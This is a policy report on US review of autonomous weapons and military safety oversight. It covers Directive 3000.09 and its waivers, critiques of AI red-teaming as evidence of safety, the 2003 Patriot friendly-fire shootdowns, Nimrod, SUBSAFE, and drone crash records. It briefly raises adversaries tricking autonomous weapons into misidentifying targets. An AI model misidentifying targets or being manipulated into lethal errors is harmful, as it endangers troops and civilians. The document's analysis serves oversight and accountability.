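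Before development, the officials check that commanders and operators will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The weapon must be designed to finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. The officials also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets and limits the probability and consequences of failures, and that the program has a credible test plan. Government lawyers must have completed a preliminary review.

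Before a weapon is fielded, the officials want results rather than plans. Tests must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat it, and shown that engineers can quickly reprogram it to correct unwanted behavior. Its controls must be understandable to trained operators and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could cause failures. After the initial operational test, engineers must test software changes to make sure the changes have not degraded critical safety features. The weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved.

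The directive sets no acceptable failure rate. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. It lists minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy as something researchers still need to establish. It also does not define appropriate human judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that in 2016 American diplomats described this vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the setting.

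### Which weapons escape the review

The directive exempts four classes of weapon. The largest is semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The second is supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attack, if they target equipment and not people. Since 2023, supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles have been exempt on the same condition. The fourth is non-lethal weapons, such as jammers, that act against equipment without physical force.

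These classes are broader than they may sound. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon, which could open fire on a formation of tanks it happened to meet, usually with people inside. The 2023 version also allows the defense of a base to be networked, with the weapon far from the people it protects. Breaking Defense warned that such a weapon might fire in error, as Patriot launchers did in 2003, with no supervisor on site. If the link to its operators fails, the weapon arguably no longer fits the exemption, because the directive defines a supervised weapon as one its operators can stop.

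Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on its use as well as its design. Just Security describes drones that could carry out a whole mission alone, though units reportedly have a person approve each attack. A change in procedure could make such a drone an autonomous weapon without any change to its hardware. The directive forbids commanders to use weapons this way without specific approval, but that safeguard depends on the unit following its own rules. The directive also does not settle whether a swarm of drones that an operator sends against a particular tank formation may hunt for each tank separately if the tanks scatter before the drones arrive.

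The acquisition rules must require programs to record why a weapon is exempt, but the public does not see those records. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. The Pentagon later told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not discuss the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped or changed a weapon.

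Weapons that go through the process may also fall short of the department's own rules. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles and its responsible AI strategy. Eisner (October 2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that the GAO found weapons and other projects with AI did not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

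### Waivers and the law on reporting them

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, at the request of one of the officials who would otherwise conduct it. The waiver leaves in place the directive's separate requirements for testing and a legal review. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts.

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of granting any waiver. The notice must include the reasons for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The requirement also applies to any directive that replaces 3000.09, so renaming the policy would not end it.

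The law requires notice to Congress of waivers but gives it no power to block them, and the notice may arrive after troops have started using the weapon. If officials classify a weapon as semi-autonomous or defensive, it needs no review or waiver, so Congress receives no notice under this law. Congress could learn more by also requiring a list of weapons that programs have declared exempt.

### The order to rewrite the directive

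On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. The memorandum covers contracts with AI suppliers, how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, and how they test it. It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while maintaining "rigorous oversight", and ensure AI systems are reliable and controllable. The memorandum does not specify which parts of the directive are unnecessary.

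The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the public policy. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or be working from an unpublished draft. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, which could hold details missing from the public version.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, sent Hegseth six questions and asked for answers by 26 June (Gallego 2026). He asked how the new directive would prevent attacks on American troops, including those that follow from an AI system's targeting advice. He also asked about safeguards for civilians in host countries, whether allies receive briefings about autonomous weapons on their territory, and which staff deal with civilian harm. Gallego raised the possibility that an adversary would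 trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing the wrong people so that the host country would expel American forces.

About a week later, Gallego had received no answer, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive requires appropriate human judgment, but it does not guarantee a human in the loop, and it sets out how the Pentagon can approve weapons that select and attack targets without further human input. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less worried than Gallego because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should require by law that humans make decisions about the use of force.

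The Senate Armed Services Committee moved in that direction on 10 June 2026, when it completed its draft of the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the directive's review process into law and spell out part of what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The committee still supports autonomous weapons, and in the same draft it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

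The repository would be the closest military equivalent to the FAA's duty to report defects, because engineers on one program could learn from another's near misses. Its value would depend on whether units report honestly and whether anyone outside the Pentagon can read the entries. The draft also gives the operational test office the job of ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, in the same year that the Pentagon asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June, and a committee draft has no legal force.

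On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would buy and use these weapons and have some of the powers of a military service. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The new command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's purchasing powers could affect safety. Under MIL-STD-882E, the buyer accepts a serious hazard and the user must agree, which gives two organizations a chance to object. If one command both buys and uses the weapons, the user's agreement could become a formality.

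### Faster approval and the meaning of "safety"

The White House argues that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" while rivals fielded autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a more detailed case. It argues that Russia is learning from every attack by its autonomous drones in Ukraine, and that the United States cannot match that pace by deliberating. It recommends that American forces start experimenting now, in training and exercises they control. It also recommends that the directive cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, which would bring more systems under review.

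The military can approve systems faster without testing them less. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly during development, and made 13 recommendations based partly on such practices. A clear procedure can also save time. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, told Breaking Defense that the 2012 directive required a review without explaining how to start one, and that the 2023 version explained the process. Hegseth has pushed for speed more directly with counter-drone weapons. A November 2026 memo seeks shorter approvals for them, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

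The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and often criticizes the industry, doubts that the evidence for such approvals shows what officials think it does. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", meaning that they keep the terms of safety engineering but change what those terms refer to. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a defined setting. Someone must already have decided how much risk is acceptable. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses the safety case to set targets, when it should show that a system meets a target set elsewhere.

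Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar complaint about red-teaming. In computer security, the term means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organization detects it and responds. AI companies use it to mean probing a model for harmful answers and then adjusting its safeguards. Neither this kind of probing nor a score on a general benchmark can show how often a model on a particular drone will misidentify a vehicle in fog. Khlaaf and Myers West compare the practice to certifying a "generic" aircraft, which no aviation authority does. An official who sees the term "red-teaming" may assume that a realistic attack was staged and approve a system with only "a veneer of safety".

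This criticism fits the military's own method for rating hazards. An engineer needs the probability of a specific failure in a specific use, and a supplier's report on a general-purpose model does not provide it. If the engineer guesses, the hazard can end up in the wrong risk category and be sent to an official too junior to accept it. The criticism applies even to very capable models, since they can still fail in ways that nobody has measured for the job at hand. The paper's skepticism about what AI models can do, written in April 2025, has held up much less well than its point about evidence.

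Khlaaf and Myers West, however, say that MIL-STD-882E defines thresholds for acceptable risk, when its thresholds only determine who must sign off on a risk and do not prohibit any level of it. Their model of a true limit comes from nuclear power, where the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper bound of about 1 death per 10,000 people per year and a design target 10,000 times lower. Such limits suit a power station, whose neighbors have not chosen the risk and can be protected without a military disadvantage. They are harder to set for a weapon, because a slower or more cautious weapon can also lead to deaths. The case for limits is stronger for an unarmed drone that flies over towns at home, because the people below are in much the same position as a power station's neighbors.

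CSIS analysts also call for systematic evaluation of how autonomous systems behave and fail. The two sides differ over whether that evidence should come before troops rely on a system or accumulate while they use it. NSPM-11 called for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to produce standardized methods of testing national-security AI within 120 days, by early October 2026. Those methods could require evidence about each use or allow general benchmarks from suppliers. The memorandum allows the methods to be classified, so companies that want to sell the same systems to civilians may never be able to cite them.

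## Failures and repairs of military safety oversight

An armed service can regulate itself well. The US Navy created a submarine safety program after USS Thresher sank in 1963, and no submarine certified under it has been lost at sea. Self-regulation can also fail when people follow the rules, as it did in 2003 when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet. The Royal Air Force relied on a worthless safety study of its Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. In all three cases, officials judged equipment that their own side wanted to use. The cases differ mainly in who could halt its use and what evidence they demanded.

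### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its computer classifies objects on its radar by flight path and other characteristics, then shows the crew a symbol for each classification. A person orders each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the computer can fire unless someone intervenes. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote for CNAS (2017) that it was one of the first American weapons to use "lethal autonomy" in combat, meaning it could apply lethal force with little direct human oversight.

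Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a Tornado jet descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when they saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. They sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and fired when they got no answer.

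Several safeguards had failed at once, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display, so the airmen did not know to follow the procedure for flying without it. The Patriot battery could send encrypted IFF queries but had not loaded the codes for a simpler form that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighboring battery, which gave them only a narrow picture of the airspace.

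The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board also found that the crew had followed the rules, but it criticized the rules, the classification criteria and the training. If both were right about the crew, operators could destroy a friendly aircraft while correctly following the Army's approved procedure.

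On 2 April, another Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. This time the system had misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and published a short summary, but its full report is classified.

Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of these engagements clearly succeeded and the ninth probably did. But two of Patriot's 11 total engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft, a rate that a U.S. Army Research Laboratory report called unacceptable.

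The board found that the largely automatic operating procedure suited a heavy missile attack, which never came. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At an error rate of one in a million, two million observations would produce about two false alarms, so even a classifier that was accurate on average could be dangerous over Iraq.

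Encrypted IFF had also performed poorly in many earlier exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that the problem had never drawn enough support for a lasting fix. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had become worse at keeping track of all the aircraft around them over 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. The Army therefore deployed a weapon that depended on a weak identification system and on crews who were out of practice at catching its mistakes. A civil regulator that found a comparable defect in an airliner could have ordered airlines to fix it or stop flying the plane.

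The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training. Control alone would not be enough, because the crew that shot down the Tornado did decide to fire. They had a minute to decide and little information beyond the computer's symbol, so they had almost no basis for disagreeing with it. Patriot also closely fits Directive 3000.09's exemption for supervised weapons that defend bases, so the Pentagon's strictest check on autonomy may not cover the kind of system with the best-documented failures.

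### Nimrod XV230 and the Military Aviation Authority

On 2 September 2006, the British Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire in flight over Helmand province, killing all 14 people on board. It was Britain's largest loss of service personnel in one incident since the Falklands War. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the government's independent review, later described the cause as "a pure technical failure" in his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

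The danger was long-standing, and the Ministry of Defence had paid for a study, the aircraft's safety case, that should have found it. BAE Systems, which supported the aircraft, did much of the work. The study ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That assumption gave them little reason to test whether it was safe, which is the purpose of a safety case. BAE Systems presented the work as complete while about 40 percent of the hazards on its list remained open. The review also criticized QinetiQ, the independent adviser, for letting the safety case through. It concluded that proper care would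 have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230 (reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the review called the finished document "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

Earlier incidents in the fleet should have served as warnings. But each year without a catastrophe made the aircraft look safer to its operators, even though fuel can leak near a hot pipe many times over decades before it ignites. Operators could make the same mistake with a drone that has logged thousands of military flight hours, especially if nobody has recorded its near misses.

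*Nimrod Review*, a statement issued in December 2009, reports that the government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations (Haddon-Cave, 2009). The main one was to create a single independent regulator for military flying, which became the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 and would be headed by a three-star officer. The review recommended that the authority report directly to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, rather than through the commanders whose aircraft it regulated. According to the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, the minister agreed in principle but changed who would authorize aircraft for service.

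The reforms also created "duty holders", senior people personally answerable for the risk to life in the flying they oversee. This resembles American risk acceptance, but duty holders remain responsible for as long as they hold the post. A joint accident investigation branch replaced the three services' separate arrangements. In 2014, outsiders including the British civil aviation regulator and the US Army's airworthiness authority audited the new regulator and found that the ministry had carried out the remaining recommendations as intended.

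An audit of this kind confirms that the ministry built the new institution, but not how many accidents it has prevented. Large losses like XV230 are so rare that even a good regulator needs decades, which the Navy's submarine program has had, to build a convincing record.

### Thresher and the SUBSAFE program

USS Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarines, sank during a deep test dive off the northeastern United States on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best explanation. A pipe joint in the engine room probably failed and let in seawater, and the crew could not reach the equipment they needed to stop the flooding. Spray short-circuited electrical components, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew then tried to surface by blowing air into the ballast tanks, but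 ice blocked the air pipes.

The Navy was warned about Thresher's pipe joints during the submarine's last stay in the shipyard. Inspectors tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed joints with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that the tests did not delay the ship, and found 14 percent substandard. At that rate, the submarine went to sea with more than 400 bad joints.

Less than six months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Navy limited how deep all its submarines could dive. In June 1963 it created the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE. The program is deliberately narrow, covering only the parts that keep water out and those that bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. It leaves weapons, fire and reactor safety to others.

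Within that boundary, the Navy certifies the design, materials, construction work and tests. Every certification requires "objective quality evidence", such as a weld record or a pressure test result, signed by the person who did the work. If the evidence is missing, the Navy does not certify the part, even if the work was good. The records stay on file for the life of the submarine. Anyone who later opens a certified system must document the job and restore the system to its certified condition.

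Three offices take part in each decision. The program manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, presents the evidence. An engineering authority sets the technical requirements, and a separate safety office audits the work, including at headquarters. Any of the three can stop the certification until the Navy resolves an issue. The official who signs must hear dissenting opinions.

The Navy grants waivers, but the engineering authority must approve them and treats them as exceptions. Under MIL-STD-882E, by contrast, the program manager can personally accept some potentially fatal hazards.

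Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, in 1968. Scorpion was not certified under SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, and the Navy doubts that the program would have saved it. Submarines also improved greatly over the same period, so SUBSAFE does not account for the whole decline in losses. Still, a loss rate of one per decade would have produced about six losses by now, and NAVSEA, the command that runs the program, reports that no certified submarine has been lost at sea.

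SUBSAFE does not cover fire. In 2012 a shipyard worker set a fire aboard USS Miami in port that led the Navy to scrap the submarine. Navy submarines also still have other serious accidents, averaging one Class A mishap, the most serious category, every two years over the past decade, according to Naval Safety Command (2026).

SUBSAFE also nearly deteriorated. In the mid-1980s audits found discrepancies, and a senior review concluded that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy had set up the independent safety office in 1985, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made the review more urgent. Submarine staff now study the Thresher disaster every year and listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. In 2003 Sullivan still worried that staff cuts would leave too few engineers to oversee the work properly.

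### Which lessons leave the service

After a serious accident, the US armed forces can run two investigations. A safety investigation looks for causes to prevent a repeat. Its witnesses may speak under a promise of confidentiality, and the services do not use what they say for discipline or release it for lawsuits. This protection is called safety privilege. A separate legal investigation gathers evidence again for a report that the service can release.

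The public reports can be informative. In September 2026, an Air Force board explained that misaligned fan blades had caused an F-16 from the Thunderbirds display team to lose thrust over California, as Stassis (2026) reported in *‘Misaligned’ fan blades, loss of thrust caused Thunderbird F-16 crash*. But the privileged report also contains the investigators' deliberations and safety recommendations, so outsiders may learn why an aircraft crashed without learning what the investigators wanted changed.

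The Supreme Court upheld this secrecy in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984). An Air Force pilot who was badly hurt while ejecting sued the companies responsible for his ejection equipment. The companies asked for the confidential statements from the safety investigation, and the Court allowed the Air Force to withhold them.

The argument for privilege is strong because a mechanic who fears a court-martial may not admit to skipping a step, and the next crew could die as a result. Civil aviation uses confidentiality for the same reason. In October 2026, AVweb reported that the FAA had issued an order protecting some safety information that industry groups share voluntarily. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates civil accidents, publishes its recommendations, and the Transportation Department must respond within 90 days to those addressed to it. Privileged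 military recommendations receive no comparable public reply.

A US civil regulator gets releasable military reports, the incident reports that its own flight authorizations require, and whatever else a service volunteers. The duty to report defects applies to holders of civil certificates, so it does not cover military designs without one. Britain is more open and publishes many of its service inquiries, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Service Inquiry (SI)* (2013).

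Classification is another barrier, even between allies. The US Army cooperated closely with the British board on the Tornado. But after an American A-10 killed a British soldier on 28 March 2003, Britain delayed its board of inquiry until the American report was available, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*.

Even US military services that fly the same aircraft can fail to share safety information. The Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy all fly the Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an airplane. In November 2023, an Air Force Osprey crashed off Japan, killing all eight people aboard. The joint office that manages the aircraft had not passed on the findings of earlier risk assessments of the gearbox that drives its rotors, according to the GAO testimony *Osprey Aircraft* (Moldafsky, 2026). Between 2020 and 2025, the three services also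 held no joint conference on flying the aircraft safely.

Safety methods are easier to share than accident data because they reveal less about anyone's mistakes. In 2002 NASA began studying how the Navy certifies submarines, and by December a joint team had proposed that the agency consider adopting the Navy's way of organizing its compliance checks, according to NASA (2002). The shuttle Columbia broke up six weeks later, before NASA could have changed much. In 2012 a U.S. Navy admiral presented the SUBSAFE audits, a method that a civilian industry can copy without seeing classified drawings, at a safety workshop in Halifax, Nova Scotia.

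### Accident trends for crewed aircraft

A Class A mishap involves a death, a permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft or at least $2.5 million in damage. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, the rate of these mishaps per 100,000 flight hours rose 55 percent across the US armed forces and nearly tripled in the Marine Corps, according to the Associated Press' *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025).

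The aviation mishap total then fell from 54 in fiscal 2024, the most since 2018, to 39 in 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine 'Concerning' Rise in Incidents*. These counts include some drone and ground accidents. In July 2026, Gliha and Freeman reported in *Severe non-combat military aviation 'mishaps' up from 2025, data shows* that accidents across all branches had already passed the previous year's total.

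The services' records differ. The Air Force had its fewest Class A mishaps in a decade in 2025, and its preliminary rate for 2026 was lower still in late May. The Navy recorded 16 in fiscal 2026, its most since 2014, according to Walsh (2026), in *Navy Class A Aviation Mishaps Reach Decade High*. The breakdown is less alarming for crewed flight:

| US Navy Class A aviation mishaps | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
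|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft, in flight | 11 | 11 |
| Crewed aircraft, on the ground | 1 | 3 |
| Uncrewed aircraft | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 16 |

The whole increase came from ground accidents and drones. But crewed flight was no better than the year before, and both years were above the ten-year average of about eight accidents. With numbers this small, a few accidents can create or erase a trend, and no single cause accounts for the Navy's increase.

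The Marine Corps' rate of Class A and B Osprey accidents, which include those causing $600,000 or more in damage, rose from an average of 8.6 per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal 2015–2022 to 13.9 in 2023 and 2024. The Air Force rate rose from 50.6 to 88.7. Of the 79 risk assessments the Osprey office had identified since 2010, 34 remained open or under monitoring in June 2025. The median age of these unresolved assessments was about nine years, excluding six for general hazards such as bird strikes.

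Risk acceptance depends on these assessments, but the Osprey office had no comprehensive way to ensure that hazards were fixed on time. It also treated tired maintenance crews and inexperienced pilots as outside its remit, because the individual services are responsible for staffing. Yet human error accounted for 138 of the 242 causes that investigators reported for serious Osprey accidents, almost twice as many as equipment failure. The Pentagon agreed to all five of the GAO's recommendations, which include a clear structure for resolving known risks and a process for sharing accident information between the services.

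Comparing the services is difficult. An older GAO audit found that their safety centers did not collect standardized accident data, according to Defense Daily's *GAO* report. The congressionally chartered National Commission on Military Aviation Safety proposed legislation for a Joint Safety Council. That council now contributes to the task force on aviation accidents that the Pentagon set up in January 2026. The incident repository in the Senate's draft defense bill would extend the same idea to autonomous weapons.

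### Independence, stopping power and wartime need

SUBSAFE's reviewers all work for the Navy, but the Navy's safety office is independent of the program's budget and schedule and can keep a submarine in port. The Nimrod's safety case had an outside adviser, QinetiQ, which was formally independent of the service but did not use that independence. Independence from the service therefore seems to matter less than independence from the program's budget and schedule, combined with the power to stop the program.

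Defense leaders can still weaken a regulator inside their own organization. A defense secretary can shrink a testing office with a memo, and a navy can relax its own submarine rules. Only a law or a regulator outside the department makes this harder. Outside regulators can fail too, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX, but their failures are more likely to become public and lead to repairs.

SUBSAFE also has advantages that oversight of autonomous systems may lack. Its scope is narrow, its builders are few, and designers and senior managers routinely sail on a new submarine's sea trials, whereas nobody rides in a drone. Evidence of safety is also harder to define for an autonomous system, since an inspector can test a weld against a standard but has no equivalent test for every scene a neural network might misread. The rule that missing evidence means no certificate would still apply, and would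 probably keep some learning systems out of use for years.

Commanders can argue that war justifies accepting more risk, and Patriot's history supports their case. In 1991 a software fault stopped a Patriot battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, from intercepting an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 Americans, according to a government report quoted by The Register (2004). In 2003 the coalition feared chemical warheads. If a crew had hesitated over every track, far more people could have died than the three killed in the two shootdowns.

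This argument justifies firing quickly, but not leaving codes unloaded, using criteria broad enough to include a landing jet, or failing to fix an identification fault that exercises had already exposed. Fixing those problems before the war would have left Patriot just as able to stop missiles. The Nimrod supports the commanders' argument even less, because its safety case missed the fire risk, so nobody weighed that risk against the value of the mission or knowingly accepted it.

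War does not always make accidents more frequent. Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight* reports that, by the first official count, major Navy and Marine aviation accidents nearly doubled in fiscal 2025, a year that included fighting in the Red Sea. But the Air Force had a low accident rate in 2026, over a period that included the first three months of the war with Iran.

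Friendly aircraft are still at risk from their own side. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 in December 2024, and Kuwaiti forces downed three American F-15Es in March 2026. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (The Aviationist, 2026) summarizes early reports that blamed a crewed fighter for the Kuwaiti shootdowns, so automation is not the only cause. On 4 December 2026, another American aircraft brought down an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, and the military acknowledged it within two days (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The prompt admission helps outsiders more than the new term does, but the full investigation will help them only if the Pentagon publishes its findings.

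## Military drones and their move to border, police and commercial use

American forces flew the Predator drone over war zones for about five years before its operational test could begin. The Predator is a slow, propeller-driven aircraft that a ground crew steers by radio or satellite link, and it follows a preset route on its own if the link fails. A larger successor later patrolled the US border and flew over American protests.

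The Pentagon ordered ten Predators from General Atomics of San Diego in January 1994 under a demonstration program that let the drone bypass regular acquisition, and the first one flew six months later, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *General Atomics Aeronautical Systems RQ-1 Predator*. The drone flew reconnaissance over Bosnia in 1995, and a year later the Air Force inherited the aircraft left over from the demonstration. Three Predator systems, each with several aircraft and a ground station, supported the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. The Air Force did not then expect an operational test before mid-2000, according to *Predator Highlights*, an Air Force briefing that the Federation of American Scientists put online.

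The Pentagon's testing office reported in 2001 that the Predator was "not operationally effective or suitable", according to *The Little Predator That Could* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. By then the Air Force had already been working for two years to arm it. *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011) follows that project from the spring of 1999 to the start of the war in Afghanistan, where a Predator fired its first missile in combat on 7 October 2001. Predators later flew in Iraq too. The testers had measured the aircraft against its requirements, while commanders compared it with having no camera over the target.

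The Predator's designers had also assumed that it would not last. Frank Pace, who ran the aircraft business at General Atomics, told reporters that in the early war years nobody wanted to pay for backup systems on a drone that the enemy would probably shoot down. A Predator cost less than $4 million and had one engine, one alternator and one propeller, so it came down if any of them failed.

### How often the drones crashed

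Between September 2001 and the end of 2013, 418 large American military drones crashed in major accidents. The Washington Post's *War zones*, published in 2014, compiled that count from more than 50,000 pages of military records obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Of these accidents, 194 were Class A mishaps, for which the damage threshold was then $2 million, and 224 were less costly Class B accidents. Slightly more than half of the Class A mishaps happened in Afghanistan and Iraq, and almost a quarter in the United States. The Air Force's fighters and attack aircraft had about as many major crashes in the same period, but they flew far more.

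Nobody died in any of these accidents, partly through luck. In August 2011 an Army Shadow drone hit the wing of a C-130 cargo plane a quarter of a mile above eastern Afghanistan, and the crew landed with fuel pouring from the wing. Another Army drone came down beside a Pennsylvania school playground a few minutes after the children had gone home.

Some of the causes could affect any aircraft, such as electrical faults and bad weather. Others came from taking the pilot out of the cockpit. One pilot crashed a Predator near Kandahar without realizing it was upside down. In at least five cases, crews left the stabilizing system off or switched it off by accident, then could not understand why the aircraft was diving. In more than a quarter of the worst crashes, the link between crew and drone was lost or interrupted.

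A Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, crashed in California in 2009 because of a faulty valve in its oil system. Investigators found that someone had installed parts of such valves upside down, and that General Atomics had bought the valves from a firm that made them for industrial use, not for aircraft. In civil aviation, the factory's production certificate is meant to keep such parts out of aircraft, but in this case the Air Force found the problem through the crash.

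The Predator had 13.7 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours in its first dozen years and 4.79 from 2009, a drop of about two-thirds. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day* gives a combined rate for the Air Force's large drones in fiscal 2011, and Air Force Times (2022) and Air Force Times (2024) give later rates. For the Reaper in fiscal 2017, Air Force Times (2018) reported four accidents in 292,000 flight hours, or about 1.4 per 100,000. The Air Force Safety Center's table lists six accidents that year, which would make the rate 2.1.

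| Air Force aircraft | Period | Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Predator | First dozen years | 13.7 |
| Predator | About 2009–2013 | 4.79 |
| Reaper | About 2009–2013 | 3.17 |
| Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk together | Fiscal 2011 | 3.8 |
| Reaper | Fiscal 2017 | 1.4 |
| All uncrewed aircraft | Fiscal 2016 | 3.58 |
| All uncrewed aircraft | Fiscal 2021 | 1.96 |
| All uncrewed aircraft | Fiscal 2023 | 2.91 |
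| F-16 fighter | About 2009–2013 | 1.96 |
| F-15 fighter | About 2009–2013 | 1.47 |
| All crewed aircraft | Fiscal 2021 | 0.94 |
| All crewed aircraft | Fiscal 2023 | 1.18 |

The Global Hawk, a jet-powered surveillance drone that cruises higher than airliners, did best of the three. It also crashed often when it was new, but between fiscal 2012 and early 2018 it had only one Class A mishap while its yearly flight hours almost tripled.

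An Air Force Safety Center engineer attributed the improvement to design changes, while Air Force Times attributed it to more practiced operators. For the Predator, practice probably mattered more, because Pace said that adding a second engine or duplicate power supply was impractical and the Air Force did not want to pay for upgrades. Part of the fleet's gain came from replacing the Predator, which General Atomics stopped building in 2011, with the more reliable Reaper.

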